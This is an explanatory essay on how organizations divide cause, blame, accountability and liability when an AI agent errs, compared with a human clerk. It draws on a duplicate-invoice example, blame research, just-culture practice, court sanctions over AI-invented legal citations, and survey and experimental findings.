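# How organizations assign fault when AI agents err, compared with human employees

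## What does it mean to be at fault for an error?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions as well as produce text. It can run commands on a server, send messages to customers or make payments. When an agent makes a costly mistake, the organization using it has to decide who or what was at fault, and most of its habits for doing so developed around human employees. The fault might lie with the software, the employee who wrote its prompt (the written instructions it works from), whoever checked its output, the managers who approved its use or the company that sold it. An employee's error raises some of the same questions, but an employee, unlike an agent, can answer for the mistake.

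### The invoice case

Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice for 48,000 dollars. A week later the supplier uploads the same invoice to the company's web portal, which gives it a new reference number. A clerk who processes supplier payments enters both copies. The finance manager has authorized the clerk to release single payments of up to 50,000 dollars, so neither payment needs the manager's signature. A colleague reviews the day's payment list and approves it. By the time anyone notices the duplicate payment, the supplier is bankrupt and the company cannot recover the money.

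Suppose an AI agent does the clerk's job. It reads both copies and releases both payments under the same 50,000-dollar limit, and the same reviewer approves the same list. The prompt came from an operator, meaning the employee who instructs or supervises the agent. The manager granted the payment limit to software instead of a person. The company is now a deployer, an organization that puts an agent to work, and it bought the agent from a vendor, which may itself rent the underlying model from another vendor. The agent, the operator, the reviewer, the manager, the deployer and the vendor could all be at fault for the second payment. In the clerk's case, few people would consider blaming the maker of the accounting software.

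### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

"Whose fault was it?" combines several questions. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) leaves the word "responsibility" out of its theory for a similar reason, calling it "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers had used it for causing an event, foreseeing it, having a duty to prevent it and deserving blame for it. Four narrower terms are clearer. A cause is anything that helped produce the outcome. Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and face consequences for it, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

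| | Clerk pays twice | Agent pays twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The clerk's entry and the reviewer's approval | The agent's payment command and the same approval, with the prompt and the agent's tools behind them |
| Blame | Probably the clerk, perhaps the reviewer | Open to dispute among operator, reviewer, manager and vendor |
| Accountability | The clerk answers to the manager, the manager to the directors | The operator or the manager answers; the agent cannot |
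| Liability | The supplier owes the money but is bankrupt, so the company absorbs the loss | The same, unless the contract gives the company a claim on the vendor |

When the clerk errs, the first three mostly fall on one person, so the single word "fault" is usually enough. When the agent errs, they fall on different parties. The software issued the payment, colleagues may criticize the reviewer, the manager has to explain the loss to the directors, and the company is 48,000 dollars poorer. People distinguish cause from blame when researchers ask about each. In an experiment that Carro and Lagnado (2026) report in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts on a user's orders. On average, they gave it 62 points out of 100 for causing the loss but 47 for blame. American tort law, the law of compensation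 for harm, makes a sharper distinction. Under that law, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so a court has to trace its actions to a human or a company, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*.

### How people arrive at blame

Someone who blames a person owes others a justification, while someone who merely judges that something bad happened does not. Malle and colleagues point out that "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" is a normal thing to say, but "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" is not. Their path model of blame describes this justification as a series of questions that observers settle roughly in order.

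An observer notices that an event has violated a norm and looks for a person or group that caused it. If there is none, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If someone did cause the event, the observer considers whether that person acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, good reasons reduce blame and bad ones raise it. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event and physically able to stop it. The model predicts no blame for an accident unless the person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

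Experiments give this order some support. When participants read about a bad event and could ask anything they liked, they mostly asked about causes. Once they knew that a person had caused the event, they mostly asked about intention. A similar pattern appeared when participants had only two seconds to accept or decline each piece of information. There is less evidence about obligation, because most studies used stories in which the person's duty was obvious.

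The model applies easily to the clerk's case. The company has a norm of paying each invoice once, and the clerk's entry led to a payment that broke it. Nobody thinks the clerk meant to pay twice, but if the clerk had colluded with the supplier, the inquiry would turn to motives. The clerk had a duty to prevent the error, since catching duplicates is part of the job. The clerk also had the capacity to prevent it, because a search of the ledger by supplier and amount would have shown the earlier payment. A clerk with two hundred invoices to enter that afternoon, and software that compares only reference numbers, would have had less chance of catching it. Blame depends on such facts, and the clerk can cite them in defence.

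With the agent, the difficulty comes at an earlier step. It issued the payment command, so it is a cause, but Malle and colleagues require more than causation for blame. The norm must apply to the candidate because of its role, and the candidate must be able to understand and remember norms and intentionally adjust its behavior to them. That is why people withhold or reduce blame for infants and for people with certain mental illnesses. An operator can write "never pay an invoice twice" into the prompt, and the agent may comply nearly every time. Finance departments will not settle whether this counts as understanding a norm, but memory is a more practical matter. An agent that starts each task with no record of last week's payments cannot apply the rule to them, however clearly the operator worded it.

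Suppose an observer sets that objection aside. Neither the agent nor the clerk intended the duplicate payment, so the observer next considers obligation and capacity. The clerk accepted a duty along with the job, whereas the agent received an instruction. The agent could have found the earlier payment only if it had access to the ledger and some reason to look there, and both depended on choices by the deployer, the operator and the vendor. Judging the agent therefore leads to questions about people, such as whether the manager had a duty to test it on duplicate invoices before giving it a 50,000-dollar limit, whether the operator knew that it kept no record between tasks, and whether the vendor could have foreseen the problem. Nguyen and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of AI harms. They rewrote the path model as yes-or-no questions and applied them to the victim, the user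 and the deployer, but not to the AI system.

### The responsibility gap

The answer to all of those questions may be "no". In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this sometimes happens, and that nobody is then responsible. The argument rests on a condition most people accept, that we can justly hold someone responsible only for what that person controlled. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.

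Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. It describes what the machine will do, and whoever then uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This doesn't work for a machine that learns in use, because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the elevator had changed its own settings in use. The error isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Society can either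 stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face errors for which no one is responsible.

Unlike the elevator, an accounts-payable agent usually runs on a model that its vendor trained before the agent paid its first invoice, but its behavior is still unpredictable. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that the number of possible full-length prompts to GPT-4 has some 640,000 digits, so no vendor can test them all. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on crimes committed by AI agents, extends the gap to everyone involved. Users, developers, deployers and third parties each lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

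Hilbert nevertheless rejects the conclusion. Humans choose the objective of every machine-learning system, then make further choices about training data, deployment, prompts and monitoring after launch. On this view, an investigator should trace those choices, grade each party by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and divide liability accordingly. In the invoice case, the investigator would examine what the vendor trained the model to do, what the manager allowed, what the operator wrote and who was watching the payments.

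This shows that human decisions contribute to every payment. It shows less about blame, because a decision can contribute to a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and both Matthias and the path model require foresight for blame. Hilbert accepts that unforeseeability lowers culpability, and lists how to divide responsibility among the many people who built a system as an unsolved problem.

One of Matthias's own footnotes suggests a better reply to him. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without adequate warning of its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The company did have a safe alternative for paying invoices, since it had a clerk, and it could also have capped the agent at 500 dollars. The manager did not control which invoices the agent would pay twice but did control how much money it could move unsupervised.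 There may well be a responsibility gap for the single payment, but it is much harder to find one in the decision about the limit.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite outcome, in which the nearest human takes the blame. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, Elish argues, the human operator of a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure. She calls this position the moral crumple zone, and the people in it had only limited control over what the system did.

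Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup systems started. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Other pipes could not replace the lost water, because a valve had stayed shut after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators, misled by their instruments, concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

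Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects that other problems dropped out of view, though she does not deny that the operators made things worse. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

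She finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that aircraft model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on AI in medicine, applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a chatbot, and who takes the blame when it recommends a drug the patient should not have.

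Two accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame this way, and Elish says they do not always. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the story broke, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after a publicized failure, and her cases suggest that how much the operator could see also matters.

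The reviewer in the invoice case could see two lines for 48,000 dollars to the same supplier on the payment list, and the reviewer's name is on the approval. Whether the reviewer had a real chance of catching the duplicate depends on how long the list was. If the company had paid someone to check every line carefully, the agent would have saved it little, a point Matthias made about human experts and diagnostic machines. After the loss, though, the two lines will look obvious. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and they tend to blame fewer people for bad outcomes than they credit for good ones, according to research that Stedtler and Leventi (2025) review in *Who is responsible*. Rank may also matter, since a reviewer in accounts payable ranks below the manager who set the limit. According to the abstract of *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*,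 a later account of the path model, people demand less evidence before blaming someone of low status, and also when the critic has high status.

Matthias and Elish can both be right. Matthias argues about whom we may justly hold responsible, and his paper ends with a warning against the injustice of blaming people for machines they could not sufficiently control. Elish describes that injustice taking place. But Matthias's account would predict that the company writes off the 48,000 dollars as nobody's fault, while Elish's would predict that the reviewer or the operator is blamed.

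### What a company can do to a clerk and cannot do to software

The tendency to fault a human also has a practical source. A company can warn a clerk, grant or refuse a promotion, or dismiss the clerk, and these measures work because the clerk has something to lose. Malle and colleagues trace the force of social norms to the human need for relationships, status and shared resources, which people put at risk when they break a norm. An agent has no salary or career to lose. A manager can type a stern warning into its prompt, and the warning may change what the agent does next, but only as any other instruction might. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society cannot hold nonhuman entities accountable in a way that contributes to justice.

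Both the clerk and the agent can be retrained or taken off the work. The company can retrain the clerk itself, but retraining the model is usually up to the vendor. The company can instead change the agent's prompt, permissions and tools, and the review steps around it. Taking the clerk off payments is a burden on the clerk, while switching off the agent is a burden on the company, which needs someone else to pay its invoices, and on the vendor if the contract ends.

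## How do employers treat a person's error, and a person whose agent erred?

### What happens to the clerk

When a clerk pays a supplier twice and the money can't be recovered, the employer normally takes the loss. Many legal systems limit what an employer can deduct from wages to cover a mistake, and few clerks could repay 48,000 dollars anyway. If the clerk had paid the wrong supplier, the company would still owe the right one. The company keeps the profit from the clerk's correct work and pays for the errors. It then has to decide what to do about the clerk.

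Many employers discipline staff in steps. A first error might lead to a talk with the manager or a verbal warning. If it happens again, the employee gets a written warning, then a final warning or a suspension, and is dismissed only if those fail. Fraud or theft usually leads straight to dismissal. Through these steps, employees learn what the employer expects and have time to meet the standard. The employer also gets a written record in case the employee challenges a dismissal.

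How much that record matters depends on the country. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one such as race. Disciplinary steps are the employer's own policy unless a union or individual contract makes them binding. British law lets employees with enough service claim unfair dismissal, and the employer must show that it had a fair reason and followed a reasonable procedure. Dismissing a clerk with a clean record over one accidental duplicate would be hard to defend there. In Canada, an employer can usually dismiss someone without cause but owes them notice or pay in place of it.

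### Just culture and the substitution test

Under progressive discipline, employers count errors, so a clerk who misread a line and one who ignored an alarm may get the same first warning. Under a just culture policy, employers treat the two differently. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, set out the idea in a 1997 book. David Marx extended it to health care and Sidney Dekker later developed it further, according to Psych Safety's *Just Culture*.

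In an interview with AHRQ, the American federal agency for health care research, Marx says managers can control two things, the system around employees and the choices employees make within it. Marx sorts employees' slips and choices into three classes, each with its own response.

| Class of conduct | Example | In the clerk's case | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error, an inadvertent slip | Drifting over the speed limit | Enters both copies without noticing that they match | Console the clerk and fix whatever made the slip easy |
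| At-risk behavior, a shortcut that seems safe to the person taking it | Skipping a second check of a patient's identity to save time | Stops searching the ledger because the search is slow and rarely finds anything | Coach the clerk and find out why the shortcut is tempting |
| Reckless behavior, knowingly ignoring a serious risk | Driving drunk | Overrides a duplicate-payment warning in order to leave early | Discipline, up to dismissal |

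The size of the loss does not affect how a clerk's conduct is classified. Overriding the warning on a $48 invoice is reckless, while overlooking a $48,000 duplicate is a slip, though a manager may find this hard to accept after such a loss.

To tell a slip from something worse, managers can use the substitution test. They ask whether a competent employee with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, the fault probably lies in the working conditions. *Just Culture Algorithm*, a worksheet for managers in health care, combines this test with checks for whether the employee knowingly violated the standard of care and whether illness or substance abuse impaired them.

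Managers who use the worksheet first establish what normally happens and what procedure requires, which often differ. If every clerk skips the ledger search, the clerk who paid twice did what any colleague would have done, and disciplining only that clerk would leave the others skipping the search.

Dekker doubts that classifying conduct settles much. "Somebody still needs to decide what category to assign behavior to," Dekker told the Flight Safety Foundation, and that person gains power over the others. O'Reilly's *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter of Dekker's book, adds that sorting people by their supposed intentions is "only apparently simple". The clerk's skipped search is a slip if the clerk forgot it, but a shortcut if the clerk chose to skip it. The manager who decides which it was may also have set the clerk's workload, and would then have a reason to call it a shortcut.

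### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies try to keep blame out of their written reviews of incidents. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Teams write one after events such as data loss, a long outage or a monitoring failure, and Google advises them to agree on these triggers in advance. In a blameless postmortem, the writers identify what contributed to the incident without accusing any person or team. They assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

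In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw argues that punishing people for errors makes errors more likely. Engineers stop trusting managers and keep quiet about what they did and saw, so managers know less about how the work is really done and weaknesses stay hidden. Etsy, an online marketplace, instead lets engineers describe without fear of punishment what they did, expected and assumed.

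Allspaw calls the result a "second story", a term from the book *Behind Human Error*. The first story of the duplicate payment is that the clerk failed to check the ledger. The second might be that a search takes a minute and the clerk had two hundred invoices to enter. The ledger would show the same entries either way, so a manager would have to ask the clerks why they stopped searching it.

Google rewards this kind of openness in public. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes before the engineer reversed it. Colleagues applauded and gave the engineer two small cash bonuses. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures or comparison, so the case for that culture rests mainly on the argument that fear keeps people silent.

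Relias Media's *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* reported in 2006 that some in health care thought a policy of no punishment went too far and could get in the way of reducing errors. Just culture allows discipline for reckless conduct, but ordinary carelessness is harder to place. AHRQ's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* (2017) notes that Marx's 2001 primer for hospital executives listed negligence as a separate concept. In the three-class version, a clerk who wasn't paying attention has made a slip and should be consoled, and some managers will think that response is too lenient.

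Allspaw replies that engineers are "very much on the hook", because they have to explain the failure in detail and help prevent the next one. Under this approach, engineers still have to answer for their errors but are spared most of the consequences. It works well with people who want to help. An employer still needs a disciplinary process for someone who lies or doesn't care, and a postmortem is a poor place for that because it is run on the assumption that people had good intentions.

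### Rules that make staff answer for AI output

A warning can deter the person operating an agent but not the agent itself, and employers have been writing rules that hold the operator responsible for what the AI produces. In Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, advises employers to treat AI as an ordinary work tool and to handle its misuse as they would the misuse of any other tool.

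Lapointe contrasts two employees. One had training, followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked the output, but a mistake still got through. The other pasted something an AI had made up into a message to a client without reviewing it. Lapointe calls discipline "entirely appropriate" for the second employee and says only "That's one thing" about the first, which suggests leniency. Lapointe also advises employers to investigate and let the employee respond, rather than adopt rules under which a particular mistake automatically leads to suspension or dismissal. Employers will find discipline harder if they never set a policy or trained anyone. This approach is close to just culture, though the vocabulary differs.

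The policies themselves tend to be blunter. In February 2025, after lawyers at the American injury law firm Morgan & Morgan had cited cases that did not exist, the firm reminded its staff that "every case must be independently verified" if they had used AI to find it. The firm warned that citing invented cases can get lawyers fired, according to the headline of Kowatek's *AI making up cases can get lawyers fired, scandalized law firm warns* (2025). The technology news site Ars Technica allows AI-generated material only if it is clearly labeled and used for demonstration. "That rule is not optional," its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote in a note that 404 Media quoted. Other employers have banned AI for some work.

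Someone who uses AI despite a ban has broken the rule even if the output is correct. Under a duty to verify, an employee who doesn't check usually faces no consequences as long as the AI is right, but once an error gets through, the employer can treat it as proof that the employee didn't check. That inference is fair for a legal citation, because looking up the case settles whether it exists. It is less fair to an operator who checks a payment against everything on the screen and still approves a duplicate because the first payment is in last week's records.

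### Who lost a job, and who did not

In one case, the employer and the court put the consequences on different people. Danielle Malaty, a partner at the law firm Goldberg Segalla, used ChatGPT for a motion asking a judge to reconsider a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority. The motion cited an Illinois Supreme Court decision that did not exist. Malaty told the judge that she had not thought ChatGPT could invent citations. Three other lawyers at the firm and the Authority's in-house counsel reviewed the draft without removing the citation, according to Above the Law's *Partner Who Wrote About AI Ethics, Fired For Citing Fake AI Cases*.

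Goldberg Segalla, which had a policy banning AI, fired Malaty. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer on the case, said an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the error to "one attorney". The judge then ordered Mason, who had signed the motion as its final reviewer, to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that Malaty paid nothing in that case, although she had been sanctioned in a separate one. Joe Patrice of Above the Law wrote that lawyers knew to look up the cases in a brief long before AI.

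Malaty does not fit Elish's moral crumple zone very well, since she chose the tool and could have checked its answer. But Mason could have checked it just as easily, and only the judge penalized Mason for not doing so.

Other courts have also penalized people besides the one who used the AI. In Kansas in February 2026, a judge fined Sandeep Seth $5,000 and revoked his admission to the court after he took responsibility for a brief with invented citations. The judge also fined two lawyers at another firm on the case $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). In April 2026, a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb, who ran a small firm, $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague. The judge had only admonished the colleague. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls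 the case apparently rare. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a partner who blamed a contract attorney and the junior lawyer supervising that attorney. The court answered that whoever signs a brief cannot delegate the duty to make sure it is sound.

Treatment varies when lawyers cite cases invented by AI. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that a senior associate said he alone was responsible for two invented citations, and that the judge, satisfied with the firm's remedial steps, imposed no formal sanctions. An Alabama bankruptcy judge reprimanded an individual lawyer but spared the firm, Gordon Rees, which had already paid more than 55,000 dollars in legal fees, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. Cozen O'Connor fired an associate who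 had cited nonexistent cases in a Nevada court and pointed to firm policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cozen O'Connor Fires Associate Over AI-Generated Fake Case Cites* (2025).

Lawyers owe their own duty to the court, so a judge can hold a reviewer or supervisor responsible whatever the firm decides. Most workplaces have no outsider with that power. If an accounts-payable department concludes that one operator was careless, nobody will normally go back and ask who reviewed the payments or set the limit.

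In February 2026, Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, said he had been working from bed with a fever. When an experimental AI tool failed to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and did not check it against the original. Edwards took full responsibility and said his co-author had no role in the error. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called it an isolated incident.

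Ars Technica had fired Edwards by the end of the month, Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The publication said it does not comment on personnel decisions, so outsiders do not know whether an editor also faced consequences. On Edwards's account, Marx's scheme would place the error somewhere between a slip and a shortcut, and the worksheet's impairment test would take his fever into account. Neither a slip nor a shortcut normally calls for dismissal. Ars Technica may have known more than it published, and it also had a reputation to protect after warning readers for years about relying on AI.

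In a consulting case, someone more senior faced consequences. Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government's employment department a report full of AI-generated errors, under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that staff had used ChatGPT and other outside tools to summarize legal cases and format citations, which went beyond what the client had approved. Deloitte gave the department a refund, CFO Dive reports, and the responsible partner was to leave.

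The department's secretary, Natalie James, believed that Deloitte had also disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output, but she did not know how many. Greens senator Barbara Pocock objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture, according to a press report reposted by the blog amediadragon (2025). In his post, Allspaw uses the same image, taken from Dekker, to describe the belief that getting rid of careless people gets rid of error.

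The evidence from software is much weaker. NDTV's *Techie 'Promptly Fired' After AI-Generated Code Causes Production Issue* relays a Reddit post about an Indian developer whose company fired him after AI-written code stopped production. He had reportedly used AI to meet a manager's tight deadlines. In LatestLY's version, a colleague describes one-to-one meetings about having the lowest use of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in the company. The whole story rests on that anonymous post, but if it is true, managers demanded that developers use AI and then punished one for doing so.

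These cases come from news reports of firings and fines, so they leave out employers that quietly coached someone. They are also limited because in nearly all of them a person asked an AI for text or code and then used it. By contrast, an agent that makes payments may act before anyone reads anything, or after an operator has clicked "approve" on one line among hundreds.

### What employees and managers report

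IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries between April and June 2026, and 43 percent said the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI. In a parallel survey of 1,500 human resources chiefs, 36 percent said unclear accountability complicates the use of AI, and 41 percent believed employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding it.

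IBM does not describe the employees as a random sample, and it surveyed executives only from organizations with at least $250 million in revenue or budget, which excludes small companies. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on using them. The 43 percent reported an impression, which does not necessarily mean that anyone was warned or dismissed, and Lapointe cautions against equating blame with unfair discipline.

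A reviewer who is afraid to stop an AI agent is a weak safeguard, however the policy describes the job. In companies where the human resources chief at least shared responsibility for which decisions stay with people, 76 percent of employees felt safe to question or override the AI, compared with 43 percent where human resources only advised. Companies that give human resources this role may be better run in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that the role itself makes people feel safer.

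In another IBM survey, two-thirds of 2,000 technology executives said they had to answer for AI at their companies that they couldn't control, according to Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026). Seventy percent said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

### Could the operator have caught the duplicate?

Suppose the agent prepares 400 payments a day and an operator has one hour to approve them individually, or nine seconds each. Searching the ledger for an earlier payment of the same amount takes about a minute, so checking all 400 would take six hours and forty minutes, nearly the whole working day. If the agent prepares a duplicate payment once in every 2,000, the operator would see about one a week, and would be right 1,999 times out of 2,000 by approving everything unread.

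Under the substitution test, the operator who approved the second 48,000-dollar payment did what a competent colleague would have done with nine seconds. Coaching, the usual response to what looks like a shortcut, would not help, because searching before approving takes a minute. The manager who chose the numbers should face the same test. A competent manager who had done this arithmetic would not have counted the approval as a safeguard against duplicates.

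Those figures are invented, and the evidence on real review loads is mostly testimony. Eighty percent of the human resources chiefs in IBM's survey believed that AI creates "invisible" work for employees, such as validating its recommendations and fixing its mistakes. In another IBM study, more than half of employees said people fail to challenge AI when they should. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer describes people who stop reviewing code as their job turns into a "review role". None of this measures how many errors a reviewer misses at a given workload.

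Reviewers also miss things for reasons other than workload. The lawyers who reviewed Malaty's motion had only one document to check, and four of them missed the invented case. Each may have assumed that somebody else had looked it up. Their failure shows a weakness in the substitution test, which asks whether competent peers would have made the same error. If a manager judges that by what peers actually did, the test would excuse all four lawyers, because each made the same error. The test works only if "competent" means doing what the job requires, and a lawyer's job requires reading the cases that a brief relies on.

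The same standard could reasonably apply to the operator if the company made the check possible. Suppose that only 12 of the 400 daily payments exceed 10,000 dollars and the operator has to approve only those. Spending two minutes on each, enough time for a ledger search, would take 24 minutes a day. A competent colleague would have found the earlier 48,000-dollar payment, and an operator who skipped the search would have no good excuse.

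## Do people blame an AI more than a human for the same error?

A manager who applies the substitution test imagines a different employee in the same working conditions. Psychologists who study blame do something similar with AI. They write a short story about an error and tell some participants that a human made it and others that an AI did. The participants then rate how much blame or responsibility each party deserves, usually from 0 to 100.

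On average, people hold machines less responsible than humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments from 2003 to 2024 in which participants dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. The difference in responsibility was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards, but results varied a lot between experiments. Participants were also judging a partner they dealt with directly, for instance in a game or a conversation, whereas a manager usually judges an error from outside. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, also calls the evidence mixed and suggests that it depends strongly on context.

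### One party, one error

Much of the evidence concerns cars. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people stories in which a human driver or an automated car made a mistake and crashed, and ran a second study with 317 people. Participants blamed the car more than the human for the same mistakes, and blamed both more when the situation was easy. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and about 47 in complex ones. Spotting two invoices for 48,000 dollars from the same supplier sounds easy, so participants would probably blame both the clerk and the agent heavily for missing them.

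These participants thought the cars were more likely than the humans to make a mistake, so high expectations of machines don't seem to explain the extra blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard without believing that they meet it.

The difference may also shrink as people learn more. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 participants to act as investigators of a crash that injured someone in another car. At first, when participants knew little about the crash, they gave a self-driving car 64 points of blame and a human taxi driver 60. They then received five pieces of evidence, one at a time, on whether the car or driver had intended the crash, wanted it, could foresee it, could prevent it and had tried to. Blame rose to 73 points on average, and the difference disappeared.

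The five pieces of evidence resemble the questions in the path model, and most of them affected blame for the car and the driver similarly. But evidence of intention added about 12 points to the driver's blame and 6 to the car's. Participants gave less blame to a car or driver that had tried to avoid the crash. An agent that searched the ledger and missed the earlier payment might therefore get less blame than one that never searched.

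Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) studied humans and machines acting independently of each other. In three studies, 628 participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which some parties broke a norm and others followed it. Participants blamed those who broke the norm, and it made no difference whether they were human or machine. By that standard, the clerk and the agent deserve the same blame for the duplicate payment, because both broke the same rule.

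People sometimes expect more of a human than of an AI. In a driving study that Stojilović and colleagues review, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver in five of six accidents. The exception was an accident in which a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. The researchers reasoned that only a human would have understood that people might be there. Similarly, a colleague might expect a clerk who paid the supplier 48,000 dollars last week to remember the payment.

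### When the reviewer misses it too

The agent's duplicate payment also got past a reviewer. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars with a similar arrangement, in which one driver steers and a second watches and is supposed to intervene if the first errs. Either can be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake and a pedestrian died, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, one by steering toward the pedestrian and the other by failing to intervene, participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was steering.

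That gap was about 17 points in the first two of the five studies, which used data from 2017. Some of it came from leniency toward the machine. People gave a machine that steered into a pedestrian 68 points of blame if another machine was supposed to intervene, but only 57 if a human was. In the invoice case, the agent's role is like that of the machine that steered, and the reviewer's is like that of the human who was supposed to intervene.

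*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants in which a hospital's AI system wrongly ranks a patient as low priority and the patient dies. A nurse is in the reviewer's position and, depending on the version, must authorize each decision, can intervene when necessary, or has no control once the system is running. Participants rated the nurse about the same whether the nurse authorized decisions or could only intervene, but very differently when the nurse had no control. The AI's rating hardly changed across versions.

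The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had designed its controls. Good controls meant that the system responded to the reasons its users considered decisive and that someone involved understood its limits. Without good controls, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but they held the nurse just as responsible as before. Similarly, if a reviewer in accounts payable proves that the manager set a careless payment limit, the manager may be blamed too, but the reviewer may not be blamed any less.

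*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In the story they were given, an employee and a teammate processed bank loans together, and an internal audit found that the team had made a mistake. The teammate was either an AI system or a human colleague, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the employee and the teammate. Some judged another employee, while others imagined being the employee.

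| Team's mistake and who judged it | Employee's score with an AI teammate | Employee's score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, participants judge themselves (study 1) | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information, participants judge another employee (study 2) | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers, participants judge another employee (study 2) | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not repay, participants judge themselves (study 3) | 59 | 48 |
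| Discriminatory lending, participants judge another employee (study 4) | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending, participants judge themselves (study 4) | 56 | 45 |

Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. When both teammates were human, participants split responsibility roughly in half, and those who imagined being the employee took slightly less than half. People usually shift blame away from themselves when they can, so it is surprising that these participants took on more when their teammate was an AI.

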